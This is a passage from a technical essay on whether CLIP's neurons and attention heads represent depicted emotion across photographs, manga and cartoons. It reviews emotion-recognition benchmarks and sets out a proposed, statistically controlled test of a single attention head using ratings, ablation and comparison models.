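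Hallmen and colleagues used FACES, a collection of 2,052 photographs of 171 people posing five emotions and a neutral expression. Each model had to choose one of the six. Choosing the option with the highest P(yes) raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points over parsing the model's written answer, and two of the eleven models did worse. When the team removed the neutral faces and excluded one model whose written answers were unreliable, accuracy was 1.8 points lower with P(yes) than with written answers. The task was easier and had a single correct answer, so it didn't test the models' ability to rank faces by intensity, which produced much of the gain on the portraits. Testing this ability on real faces would require photographs with several independent ratings per emotion, which FACES doesn't provide.

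## What can drawings and fictional characters show?

A computer-generated portrait imitates a photograph, down to the pores and the reflections in the eyes, but a pencil sketch of a smile has neither. If a component responds to both the sketch and photographs of smiling people, it can't be relying on skin texture or photographic detail alone. So it is interesting that CLIP's emotion neurons respond to drawings.

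The response may still rest on a cue that the sketch and the photograph share. Artists leave out most of a face but usually keep the lines from which viewers read emotion, such as the mouth and brows. A component that detects an upturned curve in the lower half of a face would carry over very well from photographs to drawings. It might even carry over better than a component that tracks happiness, because the curve is clearer in ink. To tell the two components apart, an experimenter needs drawings in which the curve and happiness don't appear together, such as a grin under lowered brows that viewers read as malicious, or a cheerful character with a scarf over his mouth.

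### Sweat drops and steam

Drawings also contain signs for emotion that no real face shows. In manga (Japanese comics), a large drop of sweat beside the head means embarrassment or unease. *A Customizable Generator for Comic-Style Visual Narrative* (2024) lists cross-shaped marks as a sign of anger. *Facial Expression Recognition in Anime and Manga Characters* (Santoro, Laura and colleagues, 2026) mentions steam from the head for anger, heart-shaped eyes for love and spiral eyes for dizziness.

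CLIP could learn drawn signs of emotion, such as the cross-shaped mark for anger in manga, from captions, just as it learned to connect the printed word "joy" with happiness. A neuron might then respond to both this mark and scowls in photographs only because both appear with the word "angry". It would seem to represent anger in any style, even though the model had learned a separate cue for each.

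Readers who know the convention take the mark as a sign of anger, so a component that tracks depicted anger should respond to it. An experimenter could add the mark to a neutral drawn face, remove it from a scowling one and paste it onto a photograph, then compare the component's responses with viewers' judgments. Viewers who have never read manga may see only a scribble, so the study should record which viewers know the convention.

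Manga artists also draw sound effects into their panels, and some of these describe feelings. "Niko" accompanies a happy smile, and "biku" shows that a character is startled. *MangaUB* (Ikuta, Wöhler and Aizawa, 2024) tested generative models on 101 panels with sound effects, asking them to choose which of three descriptions fitted each panel. GPT-4o scored 0.958 on the original panels and 0.826 when the sound effects were removed. When the prompt included the sound effects as text, it scored 1.000 on the original panels and 0.992 on the edited ones.

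The team had based each description on the sound effect, so reading the word was enough to answer correctly. GPT-4o still did well without the word, so the drawings contained much of the information. However, only some of the 12 sound effects concern emotion, while others indicate crowd noise or chewing.

### Classifiers trained on anime and manga

Santoro and colleagues asked how well image networks can learn to recognise expressions in anime and manga. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, uses 3,000 face images, with 500 in each of six categories: angry, embarrassed, happy, sad, scared and "Psycho-Crazy". The last covers maniacal faces, which are common in manga but absent from standard photograph collections.

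They compared two ResNets with two vision transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet, and adapted each in four ways. A linear probe trains only a new final layer. Partial fine-tuning also retrains the last block or group of blocks, while full fine-tuning retrains every layer from the start of training. Progressive unfreezing begins with the final layer and works backwards, adding another block every five passes through the training images. The table gives accuracy on 450 test images, where guessing would get about 17%.

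| Network | Linear probe | Partial | Full | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.22% | 75.11% | 74.67% | 74.89% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.78% | 74.22% | 73.78% | 73.56% |
| ViT-S/16 | 61.33% | 66.22% | 76.22% | 66.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.67% | 70.67% | 74.44% | 80.89% |

Features learned from photographs of objects and animals therefore contain some information about drawn expressions, and retraining adds a lot more. The best result is less certain than it looks because it comes from a single training run and leads the next best by 21 images.

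Psycho-Crazy was the easiest category in every network, with an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 for the linear probes and up to 0.91 after fine-tuning. These faces have exaggerated eyes and distorted proportions, so a network could recognise the distortion without recognising any state of mind. Embarrassed faces were much harder because many are smiling. The ViT-B/16 linear probe labelled 25 of 69 embarrassed faces happy. Progressive unfreezing reduced this to 9, but the number of happy faces labelled embarrassed rose from 6 to 14. The network may have learned to associate blushing with embarrassment, even on happy faces.

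One person labelled the images, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed, and happy and embarrassed are exactly the categories on which people might. (The preprint also promises 75 test images per category, but its error counts include 81 Psycho-Crazy faces and 69 embarrassed ones.)

The way the team collected the images may have helped the networks too. An existing manga dataset supplied 450 images, but it had no embarrassed or Psycho-Crazy category, so all images in those two categories must have come from the art site Pixiv or from Pinterest. If the 450 images look different, for instance because more are black and white, a network could use the drawing style to rule out those two emotions. The team balanced the emotions between training and test images but apparently didn't keep characters or artists separate, so some test characters may also have appeared in the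 training images.

These results are not evidence about CLIP's own heads or neurons, because the four networks learned from ImageNet's category labels, not from captions. Most of the higher scores also come from retrained features.

### Vision-language models on drawn faces

A test in *Representation Engineering* (2023) did use CLIP. It looked for emotion directions in a ViT-B/32 model using FERG-DB, a collection of stylised 3D characters with labelled expressions, and took all its images from one character, Mery. For each emotion, the method seeks a direction that separates emotional from neutral faces. It takes pairs of images with activation vectors h₁ and h₂ and computes

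d = (h₁ − h₂) / ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The emotion direction is the first principal component of these differences, the line along which they vary most. By default the pairs are random, and the labels only determine which end of the line counts as the emotion. The test used 512 images to find each direction and 128 others to check it. Accuracy was 74.2% for happiness, 73.4% for fear, 72.7% for anger, 68.8% for surprise, 61.7% for sadness and 60.9% for disgust.

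If half the test images were neutral, guessing would give 50%. These figures are also for the best of 12 layers, apparently chosen on the same 128 images. The best of twelve independent classifiers that only guessed would score about 57% on average. The layers of one network are not independent, so choosing the best one probably raises the score by less than that, but the results for sadness and disgust are weak either way.

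Because the test uses one character, differences in identity or drawing style can't explain the scores. But the method both learned and tested each direction on Mery, so the result doesn't show transfer from photographs. It also compared each emotion only with neutral, so a direction for "open mouth" could score fairly well on happiness, fear and surprise. CLIP could also represent an expression well and still get a low score, because the first principal component would follow head angle if head angle varied more than expression.

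Ikuta and colleagues tested generative models directly on drawn faces. They selected 168 characters from a manga collection with human emotion labels, 24 for each of Ekman's six emotions and 24 for neutral. The models saw a crop of the face or of the body and chose one of the seven labels. Each question appeared seven times, each time with the options in a different order. The strict score counts a question only if the model answers all seven versions correctly, while the majority score uses the model's most frequent answer. Both scores average the results for faces and bodies.

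| Model | Strict score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.708 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.414 | 0.494 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.393 | 0.512 |
| CogVLM-17B | 0.348 | 0.485 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.057 | 0.369 |
| EvoVLM-JP-7B | 0.024 | 0.265 |

The strict score drops sharply when a model is inconsistent. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of the seven versions, independently, would score only 0.9⁷ = 0.48. The majority score is the better guide to what a model can recognise, and all six models beat the 0.14 expected from guessing.

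These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. *MangaVQA and MangaLMM* (2025) tests Gemini 2.5 on a newer manga benchmark, but its 526 questions test whether models understand the content of manga, including the text, not whether they can read facial expressions.

### A villain's smile

A drawn character has no felt emotion, however detailed the drawing, so the emotion label has to be based on something else. A film still, by contrast, shows an actor who at least felt something while the camera was running.

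In a hypothetical comic panel, police lead a villain away and he smiles at the crowd. The artist drew the smile to show a frightened man trying to look calm. A year later, a new writer takes over the series and reveals that the villain had planned his own arrest. Readers who see only the panel think he looks pleased.

| Source of the label | Emotion |
|---|---|
| The artist's intention | Fear |
| The story, including the later issue | Triumph |
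| Readers who see only the panel | Happiness |

If the model sees only the panel, as the readers did, their answer is the right label for the depicted emotion. "Triumph" would be a fair label only if the model also had the later issue, and readers who know that issue would probably choose that label themselves. The artist's intention can instead help identify drawings that failed to convey it.

An animator posed the faces in FERG-DB, and online workers then labelled them. *Learning Stylized Character Expressions from Humans* (2019), from the team that created FERG-DB, reports that people don't consistently recognise the intended emotion in expressions generated from action units. A study that labels cartoon faces by the animation software's settings may therefore count a model component as wrong when it agrees with viewers.

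Padó and Thomas (2025), in *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, report a real case in which a picture's story conflicts with how it looks. They asked three generative models about 38 artworks without giving the titles. One artwork was Delacroix's painting of Medea, who murders her children in Greek myth. She holds them close, with a dagger in her hand. The larger of two Qwen models called the scene a "tender and intimate moment" and described its emotion as positive. The smaller one mentioned the weapon and the tension but still concluded that the scene showed motherly love.

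Padó and Thomas suggest that safety training may have discouraged the models from describing violence, but they found the same kind of error in other pictures. They think the models rely on the usual meaning of a few elements in a picture, here a mother and children. Viewers who didn't know the myth might also misread Medea, so a fair test would compare the models with people who saw the painting without its title.

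A model given the whole story may fail to follow it. In *Humor in Pixels*, Ryan, Tan and colleagues collected 2,800 multi-panel comics and found that the best models they tested put the panels in the right order only 61% of the time, far less often than people. If a model misjudges the villain's smile after seeing the whole comic, it may have lost track of the plot.

### When the model knows the character

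The Joker, Batman's enemy, has a white face, green hair and a wide red grin. A model that recognises him could answer "malicious glee" because captions and articles describe him that way, without using his expression in the picture. In some versions, scars or make-up turn up the corners of his mouth even when he isn't smiling. A component that detects the Joker, one that detects an upturned mouth and one that tracks glee could therefore all respond to the same images.

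CLIP can use a character's looks. *Comics for Everyone* (2023) relies on it to identify comic characters from handwritten descriptions of their appearance. CLIP needed a separate list of characters for each comic, because characters from different comics can look alike. CLIP also has neurons for fictional universes in the same layer as its emotion neurons, so information about both is available there.

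A model can even describe details from a different picture that it remembers. Padó and Thomas found that the larger Qwen model mistook Seurat's *Circus Sideshow* for his more famous *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* and mixed the two paintings in its description. They consider the larger model's greater capacity for memorisation a liability in such cases.

Identity may also be easier for a network to recognize than expression. Santoro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a frozen ResNet-50 distinguished four characters from the *Dilbert* comic strip with 95.0% accuracy. In their own study, the same design with frozen features classified six emotions with 61.78% accuracy. The comparison is rough because the drawings and the number of categories differ, but it suggests that a model that could use either identity or expression may rely on identity.

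Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to an image's match with "malicious" whenever the Joker appears, and 0.1 whenever a face has a malicious grin. Comparing a grinning Joker with a neutral stranger gives a gap of 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from the Joker's reputation. Comparing a grinning Joker with a neutral Joker gives a gap of 0.1, which comes only from the grin.

### Controlling for the character

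Given that arithmetic, the most useful control is to show one character with several expressions. FERG-DB suits this, with almost 10,000 images for each of the two characters added in 2019. For manga, *Panel-by-Panel Souls* (2025) describes a way to transfer expressions from a video of a face to neutral characters. The best-looking result often came from a video frame slightly before or after the one that seemed best, so someone has to choose among the frames. That person shouldn't know how the component responds to them.

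Comparing different expressions of the same character removes only the part of the character's reputation that stays constant across those expressions. If captions describe murders when the Joker grins and trials when he looks serious, his reputation will still affect the comparison.

Newly invented characters avoid this problem because no model can identify them by name. *GenEAva* (2025) creates matched pairs by turning realistic generated faces into cartoon avatars. Raters judged that the avatar kept the facial expression in 96% of the pairs and the person's identity in 93%. They saw both images side by side and answered yes or no, so they may have approved some avatars that would seem to show a different emotion if seen alone. It would be safer to have one group name the emotion in the realistic faces and another group name it in the avatars.

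But even a new character can look like a villain. *From Pixels to Personas* (Liu, Pei and Zhu, 2026) grouped anime characters into eight personality types and found that appearance often predicts the type, especially for some of the simpler types. The types it describes as simple by design include cold-hearted antagonists. An experimenter should therefore draw the same set of expressions on both sinister-looking and harmless-looking characters.

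*Examining the Effects of Human-Likeness of Avatars on Emotion Perception* (2025) transfers the same acted performances of the six basic emotions to human, raccoon and banana avatars. If a component responds the same way to the happy performance on all three, neither human anatomy nor a familiar character can explain the response. But some avatars in avatar software lack complete faces, so people need to confirm that the emotion is visible on each one.

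With existing comics, the experimenter can cover the costume, hair and background and leave the face visible. Covering part of a picture may itself change a component's response, so pictures of unknown characters need masks of the same size. To check that the mask hides the character's identity, the experimenter should then have the model choose the character's name from a list. The model would probably still identify the Joker, because his white face and red mouth are as recognisable as his suit. The method should work better for a villain with an ordinary face.

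### When a component fails on drawings

If a neuron responds to smiling people in photographs but not to smiling manga characters, it isn't invariant across styles, so it doesn't represent depicted happiness in the full sense. It may still track smiles in photographs, and the model may rely on it there.

The failure also doesn't show that the model misses happiness in drawings, because another component may respond to it. A linear probe trained on drawn faces at the same layer would show whether the information is available there. If the probe succeeds, the neuron is specific to photographs. If it fails too, the encoder may not be extracting the expression at all. The linear probes on anime and manga faces fell between these outcomes, and the gains from fine-tuning indicate that the drawings contained information about the emotion labels that was hard to recover from the frozen features.

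Ikuta and colleagues' benchmark helps to rule out the possibility that GPT-4o scores lower on emotion simply because it can't interpret manga. The model scored 0.963 at counting the characters in manga panels and 0.992 at telling indoor from outdoor scenes. However, these tasks are easier than judging emotion, and the second has only two possible answers.

Style can also push a model towards a particular emotion word. All three models that Padó and Thomas tested used "contemplation" or a related word for more than half of the artworks. The researchers suspect that the word describes how art differs from the photographs that dominate training data. If so, a component that seems to respond to contemplative faces in paintings might be responding to the painted style instead. Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Beyond Vision-Language Models* (2026), larger versions of Qwen3-VL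 and InternVL3.5 were not reliably better at identifying the dominant emotion of artworks. The labels in that study apply to whole artworks, so the results don't show whether the errors involve faces.

Finally, a failure on manga may not extend to other drawings. *VisEmoComic* (Théodose and Burie, 2024) combines images from Manga109, a large manga collection, with images from two other comics collections. If the neuron responds to smiles in the other comics but not in manga, the problem is probably the way manga artists draw smiles. If it responds to none of them, it becomes more likely that the neuron depends on photographic detail.

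## What test would show that a component tracks depicted emotion?

An attention head in CLIP that responds to scowls in both photographs and drawings might track anger, lowered brows, or the quarrels in which people tend to scowl. Nobody seems to have published a test that distinguishes these possibilities for a single head, so this test is a proposal. It uses the ViT-L model whose last four layers contain 64 heads, and it covers only anger.

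### The claim and the pictures

The experimenter writes the claim down first: this head's output rises with the anger that viewers see in the main person in the picture. "Output" needs a definition too. If c is the vector that the head adds to the image vector, let

s = c · (t_angry − t_other)

where t_angry is the text vector for an angry person and t_other is the average of the text vectors for happy, sad, frightened and neutral people. A head with a high s pushes the image towards "angry" and away from the alternatives. Yasser and colleagues averaged five phrasings for each of their concepts, which keeps one odd sentence from deciding the result, and the same would be sensible here.

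Twenty little-known actors are photographed with a scowl, a smile, a sad face and a frightened face, once with visible teeth and once without. Artists make a drawing and a computer rendering of each photograph, which gives 480 faces (20 actors × 4 expressions × 2 teeth conditions × 3 formats). Each face is then placed in four scenes, making 1,920 pictures. The scenes are a plain wall, the person's own car with a smashed window, a chess game, and a street with an angry crowd protesting in the background.

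The scenes are there to separate the scowl from the anger. Four imaginary heads would respond differently to these pictures:

| Picture | Probable reading | Expression detector | Anger-topic detector | Tooth detector | Depicted-anger head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl, teeth hidden, plain wall | Angry | High | Low | Low | High |
| Scowl, teeth hidden, chess game | Concentrating | High | Low | Low | Low |
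| Scowl, teeth hidden, smashed car | Angry | High | High | Low | High |
| Smile, teeth visible, protest behind | Cheerful | Low | High | High | Low |

The readings in the second column are guesses, and the real ones have to come from viewers. Each of forty raters sees all 480 faces once, each in one of its four scenes, so every picture gets ten ratings and no rater can compare the same face across scenes. They rate how angry, happy, sad, frightened and focused the main person seems, from 0 to 7. Three trained coders see only the cropped faces and record the action units of the proposed anger expression (4, 5, 7 and 23), without using emotion words. Neither group knows how the head responded.

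The analysis then fits

s = b₁A + b₂E + b₃T + b₄P + a constant for each person and style

where A is the average anger rating, E the strength of the coded scowl, T whether teeth are visible, and P whether the protest is in the background. If the claim is right, b₁ is clearly positive even though the scowl, the teeth and the protest are also in the equation.

Each picture gets ten ratings because noisy ratings would make a head that responds to depicted anger look like an expression detector. On the EmoNet-Face-HQ portraits, agreement about anger was 0.46. If agreement is the same here, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of about 0.89, compared with 0.46 for a single rating. With single ratings, the coded scowl would often predict the anger viewers generally see better than the anger rating does, so much of the head's true response to depicted anger would end up in b₂.

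### Choosing the head on other images

The experimenter first computes s for all 64 heads on a separate set of images, such as AffectNet faces chosen so that the same share show teeth in each emotion. The experimenter then picks the head that best separates angry faces from the rest and tests only that head on the 1,920 pictures.

Searching and testing on the same images would be much less convincing. If none of the 64 heads has anything to do with anger, each still has a 5% chance of passing a test at the usual threshold, so 64 × 0.05 = 3.2 heads will pass on average. If the heads are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 96%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 64 ≈ 0.0008. Larger searches need far stricter thresholds:

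| Search | Expected to pass by chance at 5% | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 64 heads, anger only | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 64 heads, six emotions | 19.2 | 0.00013 |
| 2,560 neurons, anger only | 128 | 0.00002 |
| 4,096 directions inside the heads, anger only | 205 | 0.000012 |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment that illustrated this point. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. The paper does something similar with a language model whose weights are random. Using 300 film reviews, an uncorrected search found parts of the model's activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction would remove those results but may not remove others, because even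 a random network passes on some properties of its input, and a classifier trained on its activations can do better than chance. The experimenter should therefore also run the whole search on copies of CLIP with random weights.

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means selecting and testing on the same data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall effect on a group of neurons, then split the neurons by their initial activity and find an effect in each half. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that using data twice doesn't always invalidate a test, which is true when the selection is unrelated to the outcome. For example, researchers can limit the search to heads whose output varies a lot without using the emotion labels. But picking the head that best separates angry faces uses those labels, so the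 head needs to be tested on new images. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of emotion in text-only models, used a separate test set when it ablated the components it had identified.

For one head and new pictures, the ordinary 5% threshold is enough. For three heads, the threshold for each becomes 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. Yasser and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, when they checked 42 occupations for bias, and found significant results for gender in 19 and for age in 7. The correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so it suits a survey of many heads better than a claim about one.

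A statistically significant result can still be trivial. With 1,920 independent pictures, a correlation of 0.045 would pass the 5% threshold while accounting for only 0.2% of the variance. The pictures also aren't independent, because each actor appears in 96 of them. It would be better to estimate b₁ separately for each actor, test the 20 values, and set a minimum size for b₁ in advance. A reasonable minimum would be 0.2 standard deviations of output for each standard deviation of rated anger.

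A claim that the head works only in photographs requires a test of the difference between styles. Suppose b₁ is 0.30 in photographs and 0.15 in drawings, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first is significant, but the difference is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.14, which is not evidence that the styles differ. *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* describes brain imaging studies in which researchers skip this test and report a difference because they found activity in one group and not in another.

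### What the strongest images can hide

A set of angry faces that strongly activate the chosen head would be poor evidence that it tracks depicted anger, because the apparent pattern may depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. In text from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

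To check how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which text collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in only 14% of the random samples, so the patterns were mostly real. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activations, which nobody would expect to have a particular meaning. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four text collections.

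Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the four collections occupy different regions of the model's activation space, so the top sentences in each come from different regions. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so those farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, some annotators find patterns much more readily than others.

All three could apply to images. A head's top film stills might show shouting men, its top sports photographs might show referees with raised arms, and its top family photographs might show crying babies. Someone who saw only one of these collections would label the head confidently, but the label would depend on the collection. *NeuroInspect* (2023) reports a related problem in image networks: one neuron's top images can involve several distant concepts, so looking at only a few of them is misleading. Synthetic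 pictures aren't a safe alternative, since *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that a network can contain circuits that make feature visualisation unreliable.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict one particular next word are less prone to the illusion, and points out that the top prompts for its neurons came from at least two text collections. But it leaves weaker activations to future work, and wrong labels often show up there.

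Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at weaker activations. They divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single text collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four collections at once, so some directions keep their meaning, but a clear trend in one collection does not reliably show which ones.

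To test the anger head, the experimenter could take news photographs, film stills and comics, divide the head's outputs for each collection into five bands, and have viewers rate the anger in 100 images from each band. The average rating should rise with each band in all three collections. The lowest band is particularly informative because s is probably negative there, meaning that the head pushes the image away from "angry". If that band is full of smiling people, with sad and frightened people in the middle bands, the head may track how unpleasant an emotion is rather than anger specifically.

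### Other texts and other models

Since TextSpan can only choose labels from its pool, the experimenter should also change the pool. Yasser and colleagues added 42 occupations and 6 demographic groups to 3,497 general descriptions, so that TextSpan could choose "woman", "nurse" or any of the others. A pool for this test would need plain entries for each emotion and expression, and for "visible teeth", "open mouth", "shouting" and "protest". If a head's label changes from "angry man" with the old pool to "open mouth" with the new one, the head is probably a cue detector. The new label doesn't prove this, however, because the mouth may be the most visible part of many angry faces.

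The experimenter should then repeat the test on separately trained models. Madasu and colleagues used two versions of ViT-L that could serve as checks on each other, one trained on OpenAI's 400 million images and one on LAION-2B. The same head number doesn't identify an equivalent head in both models, so the experimenter has to repeat the search on the selection images in the second model, then test the head it selects on the 1,920 pictures. If the selected heads in both models pass, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Both models could still have learned the same bias from the web, for instance if angry people in captioned photographs are usually men.

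A failure in the second model would limit the claim to the first model, but it wouldn't refute the result there. Effects can differ a lot in size between models even when they point in the same direction. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed the heads for backgrounds in the Waterbirds experiment, accuracy on the hardest images rose by 25 percentage points in ViT-L but by only 6 in the larger ViT-H.

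### Changing the head

The head may pass every check so far and still have no influence on CLIP's anger scores. To test this, the experimenter ablates the head while the model is running and measures how well CLIP's score for "angry" still orders the 1,920 pictures by their anger ratings. Repeating the measurement for happiness, sadness and fear shows whether the head matters for emotion in general. The experimenter should also test the ablated model on gender, age, hair colour and whether the scene is indoors.

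The test should account for gender and age. The two heads in layer 21 whose first TextSpan labels mention a facial expression, L21.H10 and L21.H5, were both among Yasser and colleagues' candidates for demographic bias, L21.H10 for gender and L21.H5 for age. Their results also show that averages can hide effects. Ablating the four gender heads hardly changed overall accuracy, but accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors and fell by 5.4 for nurses.

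The control is to ablate other heads. In the Waterbirds experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues also removed ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts. Accuracy in ViT-L rose from 47.7% to 57.7%, so removing random heads could produce 10 points of the 25-point gain.

Comparing a single candidate head with the 15 other heads in layer 21 can't meet the 5% threshold, because a candidate with no special role would still have the largest effect of the 16 about 6% of the time. Comparing it with all 63 other heads in the last four layers lowers that chance to 1.6%, but heads in later layers may have larger effects for reasons unrelated to anger. A fair rule would require the candidate to have the largest effect in its own layer and one of the three largest among the 64 heads.

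Amplifying the head should have the opposite effect to ablating it. Doubling its output should raise the "angry" score mainly for images of people who look angry. If it raises the score just as much for smiling people and empty landscapes, the head does not help CLIP distinguish images of angry-looking people from other images.

Mean-ablation also changes a component's value much more for some pictures than for others. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe this with a scale where 1 is the component's normal value for an input, −1 is its value for a matched input of the opposite kind, and 0 is halfway between them. Suppose s is 0.9 for an angry picture, 0.1 for its calm partner and 0.2 on average. Replacing s with the average puts the angry picture at −0.75, close to a full swap, and the calm one at +0.75, close to no change. To avoid this, the experimenter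 can set s to the same points on the scale for every pair, such as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, and check that the anger score falls steadily.

### Backup components

If ablating a head changes little, the head may be unimportant, or other components may be compensating for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer in a language model was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to estimate the size of this effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have compensated for about 0.3.

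Ahmad and colleagues dispute that other components take over after ablation. In four language models, they found later components that oppose an important signal even before ablation, in proportion to its strength. When ablation weakens the signal, this opposition weakens too, so the answer changes less than expected. Of the 81 later components in their sample, 52 opposed the signal, 16 reinforced it and 13 had no reliable connection with it. These proportions may not be typical, because they selected components whose outputs favour or suppress words for true and false. Nobody has shown that CLIP's image encoder works this way. Under either explanation, the drop after ablation understates what the head contributes.

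Compensation is less of a problem for late heads in CLIP because fewer components follow them. A head in layer 23 is followed only by that layer's MLP and a normalisation step, while a head in layer 20 has three more attention layers after it. The experimenter should compare a head's direct contribution with the total effect of ablating it, and treat a large gap as a sign of compensation.

Two heads may also do the same job in parallel. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that, in this case, only removing both has a large effect. This can be common in models that handle images. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how generative models answer when a picture conflicts with what they have learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed the answer on some examples, and for 85.5% of those, ablating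 any one of the heads alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Ablating single heads still shifted the scores, even when the answer stayed the same.

The anger test should therefore measure scores as well as final answers, and should include a group ablation. The experimenter ablates the five heads that ranked highest on the selection images together, and compares the result with ablating random groups of heads from the same layers. If ablating the group has a larger effect than ablating random groups, but ablating the candidate alone has little effect, the result supports a claim about the group and not about the candidate alone.

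The test can ablate the whole head, which avoids a dispute about searching inside it for a direction with a stronger effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching a direction found this way can produce an illusion, because the change may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reply in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Testing a direction inside the head would require a separate search on the selection images and a separate test on new ones.

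### From results to verdicts

The experimenter should publish the table of verdicts before looking at the test results:

| Result on the 1,920 pictures | Result of ablation and amplification | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Output follows rated anger across scenes, people and all three styles, with little left for the scowl, teeth or protest to explain | Anger judgments change more than with comparison heads; unrelated judgments hardly change | Depicted-emotion representation |
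| Output follows the scowl equally in every scene, even when viewers see concentration | Judgments of scowling faces change, whether or not viewers see anger | Expression detector |
| Output rises with the protest or the smashed car, even behind a cheerful person | Scores for "angry" change wherever the topic appears | Emotion-related topic detector |
| Output follows teeth, gender, lighting or another cue when rated anger stays the same | Scores change with the cue | Cue detector |
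| Output follows rated anger, but only in some styles, with a significant difference between styles | Anger judgments change in those styles | Undecided in general; the claim may hold for those styles |
| Output follows rated anger in every style | No clear effect, alone or in a group | Undecided; the head tracks anger, but the test hasn't shown that CLIP uses it |
| Estimates are too uncertain, or several coefficients are large | Any | Undecided |

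The first two columns of evidence may disagree. For example, a head might track rated anger well, but ablating it might damage judgments of age as much as judgments of anger. The head would then have a broader role, perhaps in processing people generally, and whether it tracks emotion would remain undecided until it was tested on more varied pictures.

Mixed results are likely. If b₁ is 0.25 and b₂ is 0.20, the head responds to both depicted anger and the scowl itself, and assigning it to a single row would lose information. The coefficients should appear next to the verdict, along with a description of the raters. Viewers from another culture might read some of the faces differently, so a new set of ratings could change b₁ even if the head stays the same.

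### Why felt emotion stays out of reach

Asking the actors how they felt while posing wouldn't extend the test to felt emotion, because CLIP always gives the same output for the same pixels. If an actor scowls once in real anger and once in a good mood, and the two photographs are identical, every head will produce the same output for both.

Researchers could test whether a head's output correlates with the feelings people reported when they were photographed. A correlation would help predict feelings in similar people and situations, but the head would still be responding to visible signs of those feelings.
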